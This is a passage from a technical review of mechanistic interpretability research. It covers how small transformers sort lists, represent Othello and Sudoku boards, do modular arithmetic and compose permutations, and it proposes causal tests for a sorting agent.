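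Their explanation is that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger adjustments and develops first. If the first layer can already do the task, the second has little left to learn. This fits the finding that the second layer of a single-stage network almost never attends to the item the network is about to write. When the researchers made the second layer's starting weights too large, some two-stage networks relied too heavily on that layer and generalised worse.

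The number of possible values also mattered. Nearly all networks were single-stage when there were 64 possible values, and most were two-stage when there were 512. More values make it harder for a single layer to tell neighbouring numbers apart.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Adding a second attention head removes the weakness on longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer networks with two heads per layer in a setting where every network became single-stage, and all of them sorted longer lists. One-layer networks with two heads also sorted longer lists, while those with one head failed. The failure therefore comes from relying on a single head, and adding a second layer isn't the only way to fix it.

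Gatmiry and colleagues don't give a mechanism for this. One possibility is that two heads divide the numbers between them, like those Urdshals and Urdshals found, so each can make finer distinctions. This would also explain why one-layer, two-head networks lost most of their accuracy when either head was removed, even though one head of that size could have done the task.

The training lists probably explain much of the apparent conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose one-layer, one-head sorter handled longer lists with all ten seeds. In a list of 50 numbers drawn from 150, the number directly above a given item is also present about 33% of the time, compared with about 6% for 16 numbers drawn from 256. Huang's networks were therefore trained on lists with many small gaps. The single-stage networks of Gatmiry and colleagues also sorted consecutive numbers perfectly once they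 had trained on lists of 64 numbers drawn from 256.

Huang's published sorter scored 97.8% on lists within the training range and made no errors on the longer lists. This would make sense if it had trouble with wide gaps, which are more common in short lists. The networks differed in other ways, including width, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gaps.

Gatmiry and colleagues left out position embeddings because they believed that a network that encodes absolute positions can't generalise to longer lists. Huang's networks had position embeddings and still generalised. Random offsets during training had exposed them to every position, and the recovered sorting program doesn't use positions.

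When the task is to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern reverses and single-stage networks handle longer lists better. This task needs only an order score because there is no current item to search from. The two-stage networks failed when many values lay close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow.

Single-stage networks had more trouble with repeated values, which this task allowed. If the minimum has the raw score a₁ and each of n copies of the next value has the score a₂, the minimum gets more total attention than the copies only if

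a₁ − a₂ > log n

With 20 copies, the difference must be more than 3. In both tasks, the solution that generalises is the one whose weak inputs do not become more common in longer lists. Using more layers helps in one case and hurts in the other.

In a set of 50 four-layer networks with equal starting weights in every layer, all needed at least two attention layers, and some needed three or all four. These networks did not show the same neat division by gap size.

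### Why width seems to have opposite effects

In the swap task, wider agents' attention scores followed the true ranking more closely. In the list-writing task, Gatmiry and colleagues found that extra width favoured the solution that fails on longer lists. With 256 possible values and lists of 16, every network of width 32 used the two-stage solution, and none of width 80 did. The share of two-stage networks fell to half between widths 60 and 62. Each share is based on 70 networks that had learned the task.

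These results measure different things. Bhalla and colleagues measured how well the scores in an agent's only attention layer agreed with rank. Gatmiry and colleagues counted how many networks needed a second attention layer, which the swap agents don't have. The swap agents also never received longer lists, because their vocabulary has only six symbols and every list contains all six.

The ratio of symbols to width also differed greatly. The swap agents represented six or eight symbols with up to 128 numbers each, so the wider ones could give every symbol its own direction. Gatmiry's networks had to fit 256 symbols into 32 to 80 numbers, which forces many symbols to share directions and makes close values easy to confuse.

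Extra width could cause both effects by making symbols easier to tell apart within one attention layer. This would give a swap agent a cleaner order score and let the first layer of a two-layer network learn the task before the second becomes useful. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest something similar, because wider networks can separate the tokens with smaller weights, which training reaches sooner from a small starting point. If so, a wide single-stage network fails on longer lists because its training included too few small gaps, not because of its width. Huang's sorter is consistent with this, since it was wider than any of these networks and trained on many small gaps.

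One could test this explanation by training one-layer, one-head networks of several widths on the same lists and checking, for each current item, how consistently attention falls as the candidates get larger. If it falls more consistently in wider networks, width improves the ordering in both tasks. If not, the wide swap agents' cleaner scores may depend on those agents having so few symbols to represent.

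## Telling a used representation from a readable one

Even if an agent's attention contains a clean order score, the agent may not use that score to choose its swaps. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) studied this kind of gap with an arithmetic task whose formula shows which intermediate quantities to look for.

Their transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D. It has to return the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

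digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For 255 in base 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the digit at position 2 is 0. The textbook method computes B^D, divides N by it, rounds down and takes the result mod B. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base not in their training data.

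Linear probes found every quantity in the textbook method. At the token for D, they read B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains. At the output, they read the answer with an R² of 0.94. A linear model given only N, B and D did much worse on the same three quantities, with scores of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.33.

The probes also did surprisingly well on untrained networks, whose parameters were still random, sometimes scoring nearly as well as on the trained ones. At the token for D, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for B^D, but never more than 33% for the quotient. Much of what the probes found about the quotient therefore came from the architecture and the form of the input.

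Next, Darade and Thorat patched the route from the token for D to the positions that write the answer. While the network processed one problem, they replaced the keys and values along this route with those from a second problem. If the second problem differed only in N or only in B, the network still gave its original answer every time. If it differed only in D, the network gave the second problem's answer 99.84% of the time.

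The quotient depends on N and B, so an output that used the quotient from this route would have changed in all three cases. The output used only the digit position from this route. A search for a small set of attention links that preserved most of the accuracy also found that information about N, B and D stayed mostly separate until it reached the output. Darade and Thorat ruled out the readable quotient at the token for D as a step towards the answer. They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so the network may still compute a quotient there.

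### The board inside Othello-GPT

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network has eight layers and receives a list of moves but not the board. Its standard version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

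*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that small neural networks, used as probes, could decode the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The researchers then altered that activity until the probe's output was a board with one disc changed, and the model's predicted moves matched the altered board. Linear probes had misjudged more than 20% of squares when used to identify discs as black or white. In 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that they can identify with over 99% accuracy whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

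Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to judge such scores. He first computes a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the same target, and then asks how much of the remaining distance the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the simple features record which player placed a disc on each square but ignore all colour changes. They predict whether a square is black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for those labels reaches only 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. For the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the simple features reach 81%. The linear probe reaches 99%, which closes 92% of the gap to perfect accuracy, so its score can't come from disc placement alone.

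The strongest evidence for a single structured board comes from *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026). Ordinary probes need 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with a vector for each square, a vector for each label, and a shared way of combining them. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary probes, and the square vectors reflected the board's rows and columns.

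The researchers then used the probe to change one or more squares in 1,000 test positions. The network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered boards almost without error. But edits along the 192 separate directions worked about as well, and they tuned the strength of the edits separately for each position. The experiment shows that the network's representation of the board affects its predictions, but not that the network relies on the factored form.

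Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once. In one variant, enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's internal board for this variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant itself. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the moves. The probe directions for the original and scrambled games had a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. The network therefore represents the board in much the same form whatever the moves are called.

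### Many rules for one board

A 2024 analysis of how Othello-GPT computes this board found many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts one example from it, a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if A4 has just been played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores the colours of B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires wrongly and other parts of the network have to correct it. It also doesn't cover the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

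A transformer's architecture favors rules that work in parallel over updating the board one move at a time. Each sequential update would need the finished board from the previous move. Because a layer can use only what earlier layers computed at earlier positions, each update would have to happen in a later layer than the one before, and eight layers are too few for a chain of up to 59 updates.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting each neuron with a decision tree at most four questions deep. These trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The researchers then removed the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a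 different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons support the move when their pattern is present, as their rules describe, but usually something else in the network supports it too.

All of this is compatible with the existence of a board, because the rules read and update the states of squares. The more serious objection is that rules learned from common positions may produce the wrong board in rare ones. This seems to depend on the training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a comparison from the 2024 paper by Vafa, Chen and colleagues on the taxi networks. An Othello network trained on championship games treated the same board differently depending on the moves that had led to it. It also produced mostly illegal games after a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not show this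 weakness.

Chess networks show a similar dependence on familiar positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), networks trained on a large set of games from the site Lichess seemed to follow the rules reliably. But when the games began with random legal moves, attacks designed to provoke illegal moves succeeded much more often.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even in the random-game version of Othello-GPT, edits to its internal board worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, and suggested that the network might rely on surface statistics later. Cao and colleagues found that the probability this version gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A failed edit doesn't necessarily mean that the network isn't using the board, though. Li and colleagues note that several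 layers build the board and read from it along the way, so changing one layer has some effect but changing several has more.

Othello-GPT's board representation can be called global in content, even though local heuristics compute it, because it summarises the whole game so far and covers every square in a form that later layers can use. Its counterpart in sorting is a summary of the list. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a weaker reason, calling the legality of a move a global property because it depends on discs across the entire board. The full set of legal moves does depend on the entire board, but the legality of one move depends only on the lines running out from its square.

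*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a stricter ideal, in which a world model is a homomorphism, or structure-preserving map. Two games that reach the same board should produce the same internal board, and the same next move should change that internal board in the same way in both games. The network trained on championship games fails this test, while the one trained on random games comes much closer. It is therefore reasonable to say that the second network forms a global representation, but not that every network that predicts Othello moves well does so.

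### What a network reuses on a new task

Vafa and colleagues also applied their further-training method, which they had used on planetary orbits, to Othello. They labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network on a small sample of games with these labels, and examined its predictions on other games. There is no right label for an unseen board, so they measured consistency:

respecting the board = P(same prediction | same board)

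distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

A network that relies on the board should score high both on consistency about boards and on telling different boards apart. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on consistency and 0.62 on telling boards apart, while a transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello training therefore didn't make the network more consistent, and it made the network worse at telling different boards apart.

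Networks were more likely to confuse two boards, giving both the same label, if the boards allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

These results are compatible with accurate probes and successful edits. A probe can pick out any readable quantity, while further training tends to reuse whatever information is easiest to reuse, which may be what is closest to the original output. A swap agent might behave the same way. The list 2 1 3 4 5 6 has one inversion and 6 1 2 3 4 5 has five, but in both the only correct swap is of the first two numbers. An agent retrained on a new task might confuse the two lists even if its critic estimated the inversion count well.

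### Representations that follow the rules of the task

A probe can also fail because the researcher looked for the wrong quantity. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

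Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy. In the middle layers, probes were perfect for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box, and for whether it could still go in a given cell. The second fact follows from the first, because a digit can still go in a cell if it is absent from that cell's row, column and box. The internal directions reflected this dependence. For the same digit, the directions for two cells had an average similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared one of these groups and about 0.65 if they shared two.

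The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Adding up the clues that place a digit in a row is enough to tell whether the row contains it, so Garg's baseline score could already be near perfect. The intervention is stronger evidence. Kniazev and Fijalkow took a digit that the network was about to place and edited three internal directions to represent its row, column and box as already containing it. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases. After edits in layers 3 and 4, the new choice was a valid placement about three quarters of the time, so the edit had not simply broken the network.

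If a probe failed to recover each item's final position from a sorting network, that would not rule out a summary of the list, because the network might encode a different quantity that is more directly useful for choosing a swap.

### When a computed answer is overridden

A representation can influence a network's output without determining it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess network Leela represents future moves of the best line of play and uses them when choosing its next move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first after a middle layer, but Leela's final output was a different move.

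They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. Look-ahead was still present and still raised the probability of the winning move. Probes could read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, but some of that gap also appeared in untrained networks.

The late layers seemed to shift Leela toward safer moves. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones required a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the internal activity so that Leela put less weight on countering the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, so it did more than restore suppressed answers. The training procedure would have put an average of 93.1%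 of its weight on the winning move in the forgotten puzzles, so the override did not match the training target.

In a swap agent, a preference for swaps at certain positions might similarly outweigh a correct order score. Tests should therefore record how strongly the agent favours each of the five swaps, because a change in the score may alter these strengths without changing which swap the agent favours most.

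### Why attention patterns alone are weak evidence

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* gives a mathematical reason not to rely on attention patterns. Its task is to continue strings of nested brackets such as ( [ ] ), where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. The obvious method is to keep a stack of open brackets, and earlier researchers found attention heads that focus on the last unmatched bracket.

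Attention doesn't have to follow a stack-like pattern. Adding a complete pair such as [ ] earlier in the string should not change which brackets can come next, so the two brackets' contributions must cancel. Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this kind of balance condition is necessary and sufficient for optimal prediction in a two-layer transformer whose first layer supplies each bracket's type and depth. Uniform attention can satisfy the condition, because the values of an opening and a closing bracket can cancel when they have equal weight. In experiments, networks with at least 97% accuracy typically had attention patterns that did not resemble a stack.

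Little can be learned from attention in Othello-GPT either. According to *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, its attention patterns are almost constant, with an average variance of 0.0007 across 200 games. Most of what distinguishes one board from another must therefore be in the information the heads pass on.

Attention can still be useful evidence. The bracket paper's results, by its own account, don't contradict studies that reconstruct a whole circuit. Kniazev and Fijalkow did part of this for their Sudoku network by examining what each head writes as well as where it attends. Heads that attend to a box lower the scores of digits already in it and raise the scores of the missing ones.

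The one-layer swap agent is less affected by the problem, because with perfectly even attention its output would not depend on the arrangement of the list. The same would not be true of an agent with a second layer.

### Causal tests for the swap agent

Bhalla and colleagues' agents are small enough to test directly with these interventions. Three accounts of how the agents work make different predictions. In the clean account, attention contains an order score for each token, and the output uses these scores to compare neighbours. In the mixed account, the raw scores are also affected by position, and the output corrects for this. In the third account, the agent stores separate comparisons between tokens and has no single score for each one.

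One test exchanges the order scores of two tokens. Researchers can calculate s(t), the part of each raw score that depends only on the token t, from the network's parameters. They would add s(5) − s(2) to the raw score at token 2's position and subtract the same amount at token 5's. On the list 1 5 2 3 4 6, the correct swap is the second, 5 with 2. After the exchange, an agent that uses the score should now choose the third, 2 with 3, which is wrong. Over a whole run, it should move every list towards 1 5 3 4 2 6, because exchanging the two scores reverses five of the fifteen comparisons. Random shifts of the same size would serve as a control.

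Further training offers a related test, similar in approach to the work of Vafa and colleagues. Researchers could teach the agent that 2 now belongs between 5 and 6, using only lists where 2 stands next to 5, 6 or both. They would also include lists that compare the other tokens, to keep the order of those tokens fixed. An agent with an order score should also place 2 after 3 and 4, without being retrained on those pairs.

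To find out why the measured scores put some pairs in the wrong order, researchers could replace the whole attention row with scores that rise exactly with rank. Like redirecting attention in list-writing networks, this changes only one step. If the agent normally corrects for position effects, it should start making mistakes, and adding each position's average effect back to the exact scores should eliminate those mistakes. Researchers would need to repeat the test with different spacings between the scores, because softmax changes the sizes of the gaps.

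The positional route can be tested through the values, which carry information about both items and positions. Replacing the position part with its average would remove information from the output about which position each attention weight came from. Replacing the item part with its average should not make sorting worse if the agent compares items only through the attention scores.

| Intervention | Clean order score | Order score with position effects | Separate comparisons |
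| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange the scores of 2 and 5 | Sorts towards 1 5 3 4 2 6 | Sorts towards 1 5 3 4 2 6 | No consistent new order |
| Retrain 2 to follow 5 | 2 also follows 3 and 4 | 2 also follows 3 and 4 | 2 still precedes 3 and 4 |
| Use an exact ranking | Still sorts | Fails until position effects return | Fails even with position effects |
| Average the positions in the values | Falls to about 50% correct swaps | Falls to about 50% correct swaps | Also falls |
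| Average the items in the values | Still sorts | Still sorts | Probably fails |

Probing for the inversion count requires a demanding baseline. The sum that the critic could use, with each item multiplied by its position, never compares two items. Across all lists of length n, it still explains the following share of the variation in the inversion count:

R² = 2(n + 1)² / (n(2n + 5))

That baseline is 0.96 for lists of six and eight items, so a probe that scores 0.95 gives no evidence that the network counts inversions. An untrained agent is a useful second baseline, because even random attention links items to positions to some extent.

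Particular lists reveal more than the overall score. The sum is 88 for both 2 1 4 3 6 5 and 2 3 1 4 5 6, but the first has three inversions and the second has two. A probe should separate such pairs if the agent counts inversions, but should have trouble doing so if the agent has only an order score and a record of positions, even though it should still beat the untrained network.

A final intervention could show whether the actor uses the summary. In the clean circuit, the actor uses only the differences between neighbouring attention weights, while the critic can use their overall trend along the list. For lists of six, researchers could remove that trend by changing each weight aⱼ to

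aⱼ − c × (j − 3.5)

with c chosen separately for each list. This adds the same amount, c, to all five swap outputs, so it leaves the policy exactly as it was. If the actor makes only local comparisons, the critic should lose its estimate while every swap stays the same. If the actor relies on the summary too, its swaps should change.

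## What small transformers learn on arithmetic and permutation tasks

Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how some small networks do arithmetic or combine permutations. These tasks test whether networks form global representations of symbols that have no first or last item. The results also show how easily networks can learn different solutions to the same task.

### Modular addition and grokking

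Modular addition starts again at zero when it reaches a limit. On a clock the limit is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. As in the swap task, the model received each number as a symbol that didn't indicate its value.

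The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

The trained network places the numbers on a circle. Number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k sets how far apart a and a + 1 stand. The network then combines the positions of a and b using two rules from trigonometry:

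cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. The network computes this score at several frequencies w and adds up the results. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, and the candidates score as follows.

| Frequencies used | 2 (correct) | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
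| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With 113 numbers, the right answer scores 1 on a single circle and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

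Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%.

The mechanism behind the sudden jump in accuracy grew gradually. The researchers measured how much the network's performance on the training pairs depended on the five frequencies. For the first 1,400 epochs it hardly did, because the network was memorising. The dependence then grew steadily until about epoch 9,400, so the network contained a general method for thousands of epochs before its accuracy on unseen pairs visibly improved. Accuracy jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

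The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure towards simpler parameters. With enough training data, performance on the training and test pairs improved together.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza. The Clock adds two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The Pizza only averages the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all give 1, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

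The weakness of the Pizza is that some midpoints lie close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is 97% of the way to the rim, but that of 10 and 3 is only 26% of the way. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The score includes this distance as an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

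Using several circles helps because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza method in a transformer whose attention was fixed and uniform. This transformer scored 32.8% when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4% with three. A transformer with ordinary attention scored 100% with three circles, and its scores depended much less on the distance between a and b. Networks switched sharply between the two methods as the researchers varied attention strength and network width.

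Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are two different algorithms. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs formed across all pairs of numbers. The shape was the flat disc of Pizza midpoints with both ordinary and uniform attention. Even the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock had this disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation.

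A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus (the surface of a ring), with one angle for each number. The disc is a projection of that torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and the network treats the two numbers alike, the first layer must produce either the disc or the torus, not the Clock's circle.

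*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that all these networks share, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. In arithmetic modulo 12, for example, 7 is the only number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

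A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind. Instead, each neuron responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and several circles combined single out one answer. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to the formula of McCracken and colleagues, four circles with random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 if the right answer must lead by 10% of the maximum score with a probability of at least one half. Eight are enough for a modulus of 10,000.

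This account unifies the networks partly by leaving out detail, such as why one network kept perfect accuracy on three circles when the other didn't. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that many circuits can implement a single algorithm, so whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm or two depends on how closely the description follows the circuit. But the evidence for a shared first-layer shape is strong, and it contradicts the original account of the Clock.

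### What kind of order a circle is

In the terms used for sorting, a circle of numbers is close to a token order, because it gives every symbol a fixed place whatever the input. But it can't be an order score, because a score rising from 0 to 112 would put those two numbers furthest apart, and they are adjacent on the circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the circle with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. The angle of a + b is more like a list summary, since it depends on the whole input.

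The circles also place different numbers next to each other. Modulo 7, frequency 1 gives the order 0 1 2 3 4 5 6, and frequency 2 gives 0 4 1 5 2 6 3. Both orders work equally well for addition, but sorting has only one correct ranking, though the scores can either rise or fall along it.

Multiplication shows that networks arrange numbers to suit the operation rather than by size. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains this as an artefact of the analysis. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 5 is the fifth power and 4 is the fourth. To multiply 5 by 4, we add their exponents to get 9, which wraps round at 6 to give 3. The third power is 6, which is also the remainder when 5 × 4 = 20 is divided by 7. Once researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies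 are enough and the circle reappears.

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) traces the closed loop to the fact that numbers can be added in any order and any grouping. The proof assumes that the numbers lie on a continuous curve, so it explains the loop only if training produces such a curve. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same waves and trigonometric rules outside transformers, in image-generating networks that learned modular addition from pictures.

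### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

Multiplying two permutations means applying one rearrangement after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. With three items, swapping the first two and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first. In the usual experiment, a small network without attention receives two permutations of five items, each as a single token, and must output their product. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

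*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea of the Clock to this task. A rotation can be written as a small matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rotation. Permutations can also be written as matrices, in what mathematicians call a representation. The paper concluded that the networks learn these matrices and multiply them.

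Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, neurons test where single items end up. Suppose the first rearrangement moves an item from position 5 to position y, and the second moves whatever is in position x to position 1. One neuron adds two numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
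| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added for x | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Added for y | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when x equals y, which means that the item moves from position 5 to position 1. The neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. If both neurons output zero, the item moved from position 5 to position 1. All permutations that move an item from the same start to the same end form a coset, and 25 such tests, one for each pair of start and end positions, identify the product.

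Every network also had at least two neurons for parity, which is whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps. Parity is the hardest property to determine from a list of separate items, but here each token stands for a whole permutation, so the network can store its parity in the embedding. How global a property is therefore depends on what each token represents.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure missing from both earlier accounts. For five items, the matrices they focused on are four-dimensional, and each one shuffles the same five evenly spaced vectors. Knowing which vector goes where is the same as knowing the coset, so the matrices and the cosets are two descriptions of the same thing.

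They tested their explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's parameters. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates a limit on how far the real one can depart from it. It ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, either the explanation is incomplete or the calculated minimum is too low.

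### Tracking a series of rearrangements

In the swap task, the network chooses a move and the environment works out the new list. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied the opposite problem. Language models received a series of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five items and had to give the resulting order after each one, without ever seeing the list itself. A ranking of the items does not help with this task, because no order is better than another. The model needs a summary of all the moves so far.

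Most of the experiments used Pythia, a language model with 160 million parameters that had already learned from ordinary text. Working through the moves one at a time would take at least one layer per move, and the model has far fewer than 100. But it can combine moves in groups. Let X exchange the first two items and Y the last two. The series X Y X Y turns A B C into C A B, through these steps:

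A B C → B A C → B C A → C B A → C A B

X followed by Y always moves the first item to the end. A model that combines each pair into this single move only needs to apply it twice, and can skip two of the intermediate orders. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm. Each layer doubles the number of moves a position can cover, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

Some models learned what the researchers call the parity-associative algorithm. Their early layers computed only whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. With three items, that leaves three of the six orders. The models then used a version of the associative algorithm to choose among the rest.

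Patching was one of several methods used to distinguish the associative models from the parity models. The researchers changed the first move, then restored the original internal activity for the beginning of the series at one layer. In the associative models, the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as information about the first move passed to later positions. The parity models also had a middle region where restoring the beginning moved the answer only halfway back, because the parity had already passed to the end of the series. When the changed series led to an order with the same parity as the original, both kinds of model gave the same pattern.

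Linear probes could decode parity from early layers of the parity models, but only from the last layer of the associative models or not at all. The parity models also had attention heads that focused on odd moves. For three items, the strongest of these heads gave odd moves significantly more attention at 90% of the lengths tested, compared with 3% for the strongest head in an associative model.

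Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary for each algorithm but don't prove that a model uses it. The models may do other things as well. But the researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation or of a method that computes the whole order in a fixed number of layers.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. The associative models generally stayed accurate up to greater lengths, and their accuracy on the order and on the parity fell together. The parity models kept getting the parity right after they began to get the order wrong, so they seem to have computed the rest of the answer in a brittle way.

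In a smaller experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer series all mastered 25 moves, but only the two associative models could extend this to 50.

Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers could not learn the parity of a string of bits, so it is surprising that Li and colleagues' model used parity as a shortcut. The training probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues graded the model's answer after every move, so it could start with very short series of moves.

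### From ten items to twenty-five

In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) tested whether a transformer could track more items than it had seen move at once. They gave it a series of 24 swaps among 25 positions and had it output the resulting permutation. In training, each series involved at most ten of the positions. The trained network was nearly 100% accurate when all 25 could move. A stored table can't explain this, because 25 items have about 10²⁵ arrangements.

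Testing on 25 positions after training on ten required less generalization than it seems to. The ten positions varied between training examples, so the network had seen all 25, and the series of exchanges was the same length in training and testing. A network can also find where an item ends up by following only that item. If the exchanges are random, an item moves about four times when they involve ten positions but only about twice when they involve 25, so the larger problem is easier in that respect.

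For adjacent swaps, the researchers trained the network on 10 positions and tested it on 16, again with near-perfect results. They first placed all the swaps of a training example in one window of neighbouring positions, but the network generalised badly. The researchers think it learned to locate the window and solve the smaller problem inside it. Splitting the window into several parts, which could lie in different places or overlap, fixed this.

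The network showed no grokking, and Petschack and colleagues leave open whether it learned a general algorithm. Tracking each item individually would be a compact method that generalises without summarising the whole list. Patching could test for this method by changing an exchange that affects only some of the items and checking whether the others stay in place.

### What decides between solutions

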